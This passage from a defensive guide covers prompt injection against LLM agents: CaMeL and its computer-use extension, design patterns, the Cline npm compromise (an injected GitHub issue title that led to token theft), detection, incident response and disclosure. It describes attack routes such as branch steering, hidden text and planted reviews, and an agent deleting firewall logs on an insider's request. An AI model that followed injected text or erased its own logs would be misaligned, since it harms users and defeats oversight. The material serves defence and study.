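3. **Read.** To extract the date, the interpreter gives the email to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. The answer goes into a variable, which the privileged model never sees.
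4. **Label.** The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Any value calculated from the date inherits the date's labels.
5. **Check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy that someone has written for that tool. For example, it might refuse to email a confidential document to anyone without the right to read it, even if the quarantined model supplied the address.

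If the supplier's email contains an instruction to send out the shop's customer list, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return text, and the program has no line that sends the list.

*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper by other researchers, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. But CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks (30 percent) when no attack was present. The unprotected agent in the test by Hempel and colleagues completed 82.7 percent of AgentDojo tasks. The two studies used different set-ups, so the gap of about 53 percentage points is only a rough guide to how much CaMeL reduces task completion.

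Peters-Gill and colleagues are more favourable, describing CaMeL's loss of performance on AgentDojo as "comparatively modest". One of them, Ilia Shumailov, helped to design CaMeL, while *SecureClaw* presents a rival system that completed 59 of the same 97 tasks. The models and the adaptation may explain some of the disagreement. In tests of their own extension of CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that stronger models lost less performance, perhaps because they plan better. The type of task matters too. Hempel and colleagues report that defences with a fixed plan completed almost no work on open-ended tasks, where the agent needs the result of one step to choose the next.

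### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's design guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan, even if the quarantined model follows every injection it reads. The guarantee does not apply if the user pastes an attacker's text into the request, because the privileged model reads the request.

The supplier's email can still give a false delivery date, because the policy checks whether the warehouse may receive the date but cannot check whether it is true. The policies may also be wrong, since people have to write them for each tool. Foerster and colleagues know of no automatic way to derive them.

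A plan with branches can leak private information even when every action passes its check. Dongol models an agent that sends a harmless "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer. If the quarantined model has read private notes, an injection can make its answer depend on them, and the recipient learns one fact about the notes from the number. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also labels values according to the conditions that led to them, but Dongol did not model it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) observes that systems of this type often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and advises reviewers to examine those relaxations most closely.

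The guarantee also does not automatically hold when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which each agent used CaMeL separately. One agent put a database value into a message to another, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and planned its actions from it. On the researchers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when CaMeL protected each agent separately. No attacks succeeded once the agents had separate channels for instructions and data.

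Some tasks are impossible under CaMeL. If an employee says "do whatever this customer's email asks", the steps are in the untrusted text, and the privileged model cannot plan them without reading it.

### CaMeL for computer use

An email tool does much the same thing every time, so a model can plan its use in advance. Planning is harder for an agent that operates a screen, because a click might close a notice or place an order depending on what is under the pointer. In January 2026, Foerster and colleagues extended CaMeL to such agents. The privileged model still never sees the screen. It writes one long program covering the situations it expects, such as a browser that is already open or a cookie notice that blocks the page. As the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen, and the interpreter picks the branch that matches. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches,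 compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

The researchers report that the design keeps up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. That figure is for the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without the defence, and it counts a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the protected agent completed 28 percent of them, which is probably closer to what a user who runs a task once would see.

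The extension stops an outsider from adding actions, but an outsider can still influence which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". For example, if a plan includes closing cookie notices, the agent could click an advert that looks like one. They left out CaMeL's policies because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could be applied to. They tried checking the screen against the page's code and against a second model's output, but their own attacks got past both checks.

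*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) compares this extension with a newer design called SA-CUA. An earlier design, in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), hid the untrusted parts of a web page, such as reviews, from the agent. SA-CUA starts with the whole screen hidden and reveals only what the site's operator controls, so a gap in the labelling usually makes the task fail rather than causing a breach. If the agent needs a value from a hidden part, software first checks it against an independent source, such as the user's contact book. The table shows results on 65 tasks in which the page presented a harmful step as necessary.

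| Planning model | Design | Tasks where an attack succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Unprotected | 46.2% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | CaMeL extension | 0% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Unprotected | 38.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | CaMeL extension | 0% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | SA-CUA | 0% | 81.5% |

SA-CUA lost more performance on ordinary tasks without attacks. On a small part of OSWorld, it completed 31 to 39 percent of tasks, against 58 percent for the unprotected agents and 8 percent for the CaMeL extension. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it also used about four times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, even with caching. Seip and colleagues acknowledge that it does not protect confidentiality, so the agent might still post private information in public. It also cannot safely buy a laptop that must meet some condition if the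 seller's description is the only way to check.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL tries to keep an agent fairly general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to become reliably safe with current language models, and suggest building agents for narrower jobs. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to apply it:

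- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results.
- **Plan then execute.** The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model call handles each document and returns something too limited to carry an instruction, such as a number. Software or another model then combines the answers.
- **Dual LLM.** A privileged model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined one reads untrusted text. The privileged model handles the answers as variables, without seeing them.
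- **Code then execute.** The privileged model writes a complete program, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimisation.** The software turns the user's message into a request, such as a database query, and deletes the message before the model writes its reply.

The table matches these patterns to the systems in earlier sections. None of the paper's ten case studies includes a crawler, and most of their RAG examples search trusted material, so the crawler and RAG rows extend the patterns by analogy.

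| System | Suitable pattern | How it would work | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Action selector or context minimisation | The model chooses an approved action, or answers from a query result after the software has deleted the message | Trigger the wrong approved action |
| Document tool | Map-reduce | A separate call scores each CV against fixed criteria | Raise the score of their own CV, but not lower a rival's |
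| Crawler | Map-reduce | A separate call gives each page a label from a fixed list | Get the wrong label for their own page |
| RAG system | Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads the passages, and the answer goes to the user without passing through a model that has tools | Plant false facts in the answer |
| Email agent | Plan then execute, or code then execute | The agent fixes its actions before it opens any mail | Change the content of a planned message |
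| Coding agent | Dual LLM with a strict format | The agent sees the names of functions in outside code, but not its comments or documentation | Supply code that is itself malicious |

In the last row, the agent loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. In the second row, the employer can still rank candidates, but the tool can no longer write a free-form comparison of their CVs from the full text. Every pattern removes some ability, and the designer has to decide whether the task requires it.

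### Asking a person to confirm

Many products ask the user to approve an action before it happens. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider this reasonable for an email assistant, because the user has just asked for a message and can spot a wrong recipient on a desktop screen. Checking the same message by voice is much harder, and even a careful reader can miss private data encoded in invisible characters.

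They are less hopeful about coding agents, which would need approval for many commands that users cannot judge. A misled agent could also bypass approval by writing code that depends on a malicious package, which the programmer then installs. These arguments do not rest on measurements, but they fit the Anthropic study described earlier, in which most testers approved a dangerous command. Seip and colleagues cite approval fatigue as a reason to have the user specify the task carefully at the start and then leave the agent alone.

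If the model writes the summary that a user sees before approving an action, a misled model can describe a payment to a thief as a routine invoice, and the user may approve it. Ordinary software should instead build the approval request from the tool call itself and show the recipient, amount and message in full.

The approval should also cover only that exact call. Dongol compares two versions of an agent that sends replies. In the first, the user's approval lets the agent use the sending tool once. If the agent follows an injected message, it can use that approval to send private data, which leaves the user's own reply blocked. In the second, the user approves the exact reply, so the agent can't send anything else. A small leak remains, because an attacker who can time the reply may learn whether a private value matches it.

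Asking a person to confirm an action is most useful when the action is rare, serious and quick to check. The person should also have a reason to refuse. For example, asking a customer to confirm a refund doesn't protect the shop if the customer is trying to cheat it.

### The shop's assistant, redesigned

The clothes shop's assistant had 16 dangerous pairings because its four entry points and four effects shared one context. The shop can apply the privilege-drop rule to the two entry points that belong to people outside the conversation. Before the application adds a product review or the supplier's page to the context, it removes the assistant's ability to produce links, make refunds and save notes. These abilities stay off while the text remains in the context.

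This removes six pairings. Neither a reviewer nor anyone who alters the supplier's page can now obtain a customer's order history, trigger a refund or leave an instruction for later conversations. The lethal trifecta is also broken in those conversations, because there is no link to carry data out.

Strictly applied, the rule would go further and prevent the assistant from ever making a refund. A courier can add to the order notes but has no right to refund an order, so no conversation containing the notes should allow refunds, and the application loads the notes into every conversation. The shop therefore relies on other controls for the notes, as it does for customers' messages, and applies these controls in every conversation.

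| Remaining pairings | What covers them | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text, from all four entry points (4) | Software removes outside web addresses and phone numbers, and displays prices and delivery status directly from the shop's records | Some useful contact details. False statements remain possible |
| Clickable link, from customer messages and order notes (2) | The assistant chooses from fixed links to the shop's own pages, with no customer data in the address | Links to couriers, suppliers and other outside sites |
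| Refund, from customer messages and order notes (2) | Software checks that the order belongs to the customer and that the warehouse has received the goods, applies a cap, and asks the customer to confirm the exact amount | Instant refunds for lost parcels, which now go to staff |
| Saved note, from customer messages and order notes (2) | The assistant fills in a form with a product and a fixed remark such as "runs small", and an employee approves it | Free-text notes, and the speed of automatic ones |

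The warehouse check stops a dishonest customer from keeping both the money and the jacket. The confirmation protects an honest customer when their pasted text or a courier's note contains a request for a refund they did not want. The reply text has the weakest protection of the four, because a planted review can still make the assistant give bad advice about a jacket.

An employee should also check or delete the existing file of notes, which may already contain an injected instruction.

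The main inconvenience for customers is that they cannot ask about reviews and get a refund in the same conversation. The application can start a new conversation for the refund and look up the order again in the database. It must not copy the assistant's earlier replies into the new conversation, because they may repeat an instruction from a review. A customer who wants a refund because a jacket doesn't match the supplier's measurements will need an employee, since the assistant can no longer both read the supplier's page and issue a refund.

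If that happens often, the shop could use map-reduce for reviews. A separate model call would turn each review into fixed ratings for fit, quality and price, and the assistant would see only the totals. The assistant could then keep its tools, and a dishonest review would count no more than any other bad review. Customers could no longer ask what reviewers wrote. Whichever version it chooses, the shop should repeat the 100 routine questions from its test plan.

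## Detecting, handling and reporting attacks in live systems

Some attacks can still get past the clothes shop's redesigned assistant, so the shop has to notice them and repair the damage. How much effort this deserves depends partly on how often attackers use prompt injection.

### Attempts, demonstrations and confirmed attacks

Attempted attacks are the easiest to count. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports that, in the security company's own monitoring, detections of long malicious passages rose about fivefold between March and May, when they approached 1 percent of everything observed. Detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Check Point's promotional page *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* has the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months", but the underlying figure counts passages by length. Check Point Research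 infers that many of the long passages were indirect injections, because long passages typically come from documents, web pages and tool results.

The rise may also have causes other than an increase in attacks. Agents now read more outside material, and a longer text gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless passages would report an attack rate of 1 percent even if there were no attacks. The published figures include neither a false-alarm rate nor a count of successful attacks. Check Point also sells protection against these attacks.

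In May, Check Point Research described phishing emails with invisible text meant to get past AI email filters. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents. These reports are evidence that criminals are attempting and preparing attacks, but not that the attacks have caused losses.

Check Point Research found criminals using planted configuration files, mainly to jailbreak their own coding agents by changing the agents' settings, as an intruder who breached Mexican government agencies did. This is a misuse of AI but not prompt injection, because nobody injected text into a victim's system.

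| Evidence | Examples | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Hidden text on web pages and in phishing emails, links that plant recommendations in memory, Alibaba Cloud's error messages | No confirmed loss |
| Demonstrations | EchoLeak, the Agentforce leak, a test in which a calendar invitation made Perplexity's Comet browser give up saved passwords | No known loss outside researchers' tests |
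| Attacks or traps that worked on live systems | The recruitment bot on Twitter, ICML's hidden phrases, the Cline compromise | Embarrassment, the exposure of reviewers who broke a rule, an unauthorised software release |

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Its developers keep the code on GitHub and publish a command-line version through npm, a public registry of software packages. Three accounts cover most of what happened: Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026); *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), by Adnan Khan, who found the flaw; and Bargury's investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

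1. **Entry point.** On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent that read each new issue and could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and its title went straight into the agent's prompt.
2. **Warning.** Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and followed up three times without getting a substantive reply.
3. **Injection.** On 28 January, an unknown account opened an issue with an instruction in its title. Within about five minutes, the account closed the issue and renamed it "user error". The wording copied Khan's tests, which had been visible in a public copy of the project.
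4. **Theft.** The agent's job had few permissions, but it shared a store of temporary files with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. Altered files in that store could run inside the publishing job, which held the tokens (secret keys) for releasing software.
5. **Incomplete repair.** Khan published the flaw on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token. The next day, an anonymous emailer told Khan that stolen tokens still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.
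6. **Release.** On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, a separate agent program. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

The injection and the theft are less certain than the rest. Cline confirms the flaw and the stolen token but describes only how an attacker could get from one to the other. Khan saw suspicious failures in the nightly job from 31 January to 3 February. Bargury recovered the deleted issue from a public archive and attributes the whole attack to the issue's author with high confidence. But the attacker's scripts are gone, and none of these accounts contains direct proof that the same person used the token three weeks later. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* therefore says an unknown actor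 "reportedly" exploited the flaw. The issue is still by far the most likely route.

The number of people affected is unknown. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, counted about 4,000 downloads of the altered version. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reported this as roughly 4,000 developer systems, but one person may download a package several times, and automated build machines download packages too. The download count is plausible, since a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database says Cline usually gets about 90,000 npm downloads a week, which is roughly 4,300 every eight hours. The attack did not affect Cline's code editor extensions, which are much more widely used.

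Cline considers the effect on users low, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and nobody accessed user data. Likhith considers it dangerous to install OpenClaw secretly, because it has broad access to the computer and can keep running after the user removes Cline. Cline has an interest in playing down the incident, and Likhith's employer, StepSecurity, sells tools that detect such releases. No theft from users is known, but an attacker could have used the same token to send malicious software to everyone who downloaded the package.

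The agent might have passed a review of its direct permissions, because it could only read the code and write to issues. Its more dangerous effect was indirect, through the shared store. Cline has since stopped using that store in publishing jobs and replaced long-lived npm tokens with credentials tied to a particular automated run. It also says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands.

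### Few documented losses, or few noticed ones

Several points support the view that people overstate the danger. In the four years since Goodside's examples, researchers have published many demonstrations, but very few losses have been publicly reported. Vendors fixed many of the demonstrated flaws before any criminal is known to have used them. Google's crawl study found mostly crude text, and the models in Khodayari and Acharya's tests rarely followed such text. Much of the alarm comes from companies that sell protection. Even the Cline attack, one of the best documented, did little known damage.

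The opposing argument is that victims would often not know they had been attacked. A job candidate cannot tell that they missed out on an interview because of a hidden line in someone else's CV, and the EchoLeak attack kept the malicious email out of the assistant's references. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker uses a purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

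Cline's developers apparently did not notice the theft of the token when it happened. Their first audit looked for unauthorised releases and found none because the thief had not yet made one. An intruder who had quietly kept or sold the token might have left no public trace. Organisations are giving more agents more permissions, so the number of possible victims is growing.

Let S be the number of successful attacks, d the share that victims notice and r the share of those that become public. The public record then contains

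S × d × r

cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 attacks succeed, victims notice half of them and 80 percent of those become public. The record contains four cases. It also contains four if 2,000 attacks succeed, victims notice 2 percent and 10 percent of those become public.

The record of known incidents counts against the claim that criminals already use prompt injection for theft on a massive scale. Large thefts tend to surface because victims notice that their money is missing or that they have lost their accounts, as happened with the Instagram takeovers. The record is much weaker evidence about copied documents and biased decisions. An independent search of complete logs from a random sample of agents, including those whose owners suspect nothing, would help to settle the dispute. Until then, an operator can't treat a lack of known incidents as evidence that a particular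 system is safe, especially if the system keeps no useful logs.

### What to log

An investigator has to find out what the model read, who wrote it and what happened next. For each run, the operator should record:

- the full context, with the source, author and time of each passage
- the model, its settings and the version of the system prompt
- every tool call, with its inputs, its result and whether the software allowed it
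- every outside address the application contacted, including addresses of images
- every approval, with the exact request the person saw
- every change to memory, a document index or a settings file

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and keeping unified logs of exchanges between agents. It warns that tools may act outside the part of the system the operator monitors. An agent also must not be able to alter its own logs. In one of the guidance's scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

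Full logs can be very large and repetitive. An operator can save space by storing each document version once and recording which runs used it. The logs will contain private data, so few people should have access. They may also contain the attacker's text, so an AI assistant used to search them should not have tools that could do harm.

### Signs of an attack

None of these signs proves an attack, but each is worth checking.

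| Sign | What may be happening | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several failed or refused tool calls | An attacker is revising the text after each failure | A fault in the tool or an expired password |
| A tool call unrelated to the user's request | The agent is following someone else's instruction | An unusual but valid way to do the task |
| A connection to an unfamiliar address, or a long string of data in an address | Private data is leaving | A new supplier, or ordinary tracking codes |
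| A change to memory or settings soon after the agent reads outside text | An attacker wants the instruction to last | The user asked the agent to remember something |
| The same odd advice in unrelated conversations | One stored passage is affecting many answers | Many customers have asked about the same product |

Refused calls are especially useful for detecting attacks when honest use should almost never produce them. If the shop's assistant requests a refund on another customer's order, the software blocks it, but the shop should still investigate because the next attempt may use a route that the software does not block. An alert that requires two signs, such as a refused call soon after the assistant read a new review, will produce fewer false alarms than an alert based on either sign alone.

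In the Cline case, Likhith reports that StepSecurity flagged the altered package 14 minutes after its release. An automated process had published earlier versions with a verifiable record of their origin, but someone published this one by hand without that record. The check did not depend on recognising attack wording.

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations to consider live monitoring and a way to interrupt or halt an agent. If staff cannot stop the agent themselves, an attack they detect may finish before they find someone who can.

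### Responding to an attack

Suppose the shop's staff discover that the original assistant copied an instruction from a product review into its shared notes. Deleting the review would leave the copy in place. A fuller response would go as follows.

1. **Stop the agent and preserve the evidence.** Staff disable its tools, then copy the logs, the notes and the review before deleting anything. The issue that probably started the Cline attack survived only because a public archive had kept it.
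2. **Revoke credentials.** This includes every password and token the agent could have reached, directly or through a shared system, even if the logs do not show that it used them. Staff should try each old credential to confirm that it fails. Cline relied on a management page that listed no active tokens, and the exposed one still worked.
3. **Find every copy.** The text may be in cached pages, summaries, saved conversations and other agents' messages. The model may have reworded it, so staff should search by source and time as well as by phrase.
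4. **Delete the text at its source, then rebuild the index.** If staff clean the index first, the next round of ingestion can bring the text back.
5. **Clear the affected memory.** The safest course is to restore a version from before the agent first read the text. If there isn't one, the shop may have to erase the shared notes and lose some useful remarks about sizes.
6. **Trace other readers.** Staff list every conversation and agent that received the review, the note or anything derived from them. They repeat the search for each affected agent until they find no more.
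7. **Repair the harm.** The shop reverses wrongful refunds, corrects false advice and tells customers whose data may have left. Data-protection law may set a deadline for reporting a leak.
8. **Close the route and test it.** Before restarting the assistant, testers submit the same kind of text to a copy of the system. They also try different wording.

The shop can prepare for much of this. A dated backup of the notes makes the fifth step quick, and records of which passages entered each conversation make the sixth possible.

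### Disclosure and CVE numbers

Someone who finds a flaw in a product normally reports it privately, so that the maker can repair it before attackers learn how it works. Cline's repair came 39 days after Khan's first report, although Khan had used both GitHub's private reporting system and the security address that Cline advertised. Bargury dates the malicious issue to 12 days before Khan's public post, which suggests that the post did not cause the attack. Khan's earlier tests in a public copy of the project probably did help the attacker, so researchers should keep such tests private.

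A CVE number publicly identifies a security flaw so that customers, researchers and security software can refer to the same problem. Organisations authorised by the CVE programme assign the numbers, and large vendors often do so for their own products. Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-21520 to a prompt injection flaw in Copilot Studio. It also gave EchoLeak a number, although it had repaired that flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install.

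CVE numbers are most clearly useful for software that customers run themselves, because customers need to know which versions are unsafe. Check Point Research found two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. CVE-2025-59536 let a project's settings run an attacker's command when the agent opened the project. CVE-2026-21852 let an attacker redirect a developer's session and capture access keys. Anthropic has fixed both.

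Some reports of prompt injection have earned the finder a reward but produced no CVE number. A company may pay for useful information without deciding that its product has a flaw that needs a public identifier. It may regard the behaviour as a general weakness of language models, or see no need for a number when it can fix an online service without customers having to do anything. The flaw may also lie in how one organisation set up its agent, so other customers have no faulty version to replace.

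Such records may reveal little about prompt injection, as the Cline incident shows. Its entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, is *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which has a GitHub identifier but no CVE number. The entry's title refers to an unauthorised release, so a search for "prompt injection" in titles would miss it. CVE counts are therefore a poor measure of how many prompt injection flaws exist, and an even poorer measure of attacks, since many numbered flaws have no known victims. Buyers should also ask vendors how they announce flaws that get no CVE number.

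### Standards and government guidance

ETSI, a European standards body, published technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025 and a later version, the European Standard EN 304 223, that December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Organisations normally follow such standards voluntarily, but a customer can require compliance in a contract.

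On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents that gives more detailed advice but sets no requirements. The table compares the parts that matter most after an attack has begun.

| Task | ETSI standard | Joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Operators shall log system and user actions | Record tool use and results in a form people can read |
| Detection | Operators should analyse logs for breaches and unexpected behaviour | Monitor internal steps and changes in identity or privileges |
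| Planning | Developers and operators shall create, test and maintain incident and recovery plans | Develop and test procedures for a compromised agent |
| Recovery | Operators should be able to restore a known good state | Keep versions that allow a return to safe behaviour |
| Disclosure | Developers and operators shall publish a clear policy for reporting flaws | Share useful intelligence with trusted partners |

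ETSI also requires developers to tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators to tell users. If the NCSC is right that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, this requirement applies to almost every product that gives a language model untrusted text. A supplier that claims to meet the standard should therefore be able to show the warning it gives its customers.

Compliance with the ETSI standard does not prove that anyone has tested a system for prompt injection. The standard's introduction names indirect prompt injection as a risk, but its requirement to analyse threats gives other examples, such as data poisoning. A buyer should ask to see the threat analysis and check that it covers each entry point. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take a stricter position on agents, advising organisations to use them only for low-risk tasks that involve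 nothing sensitive.
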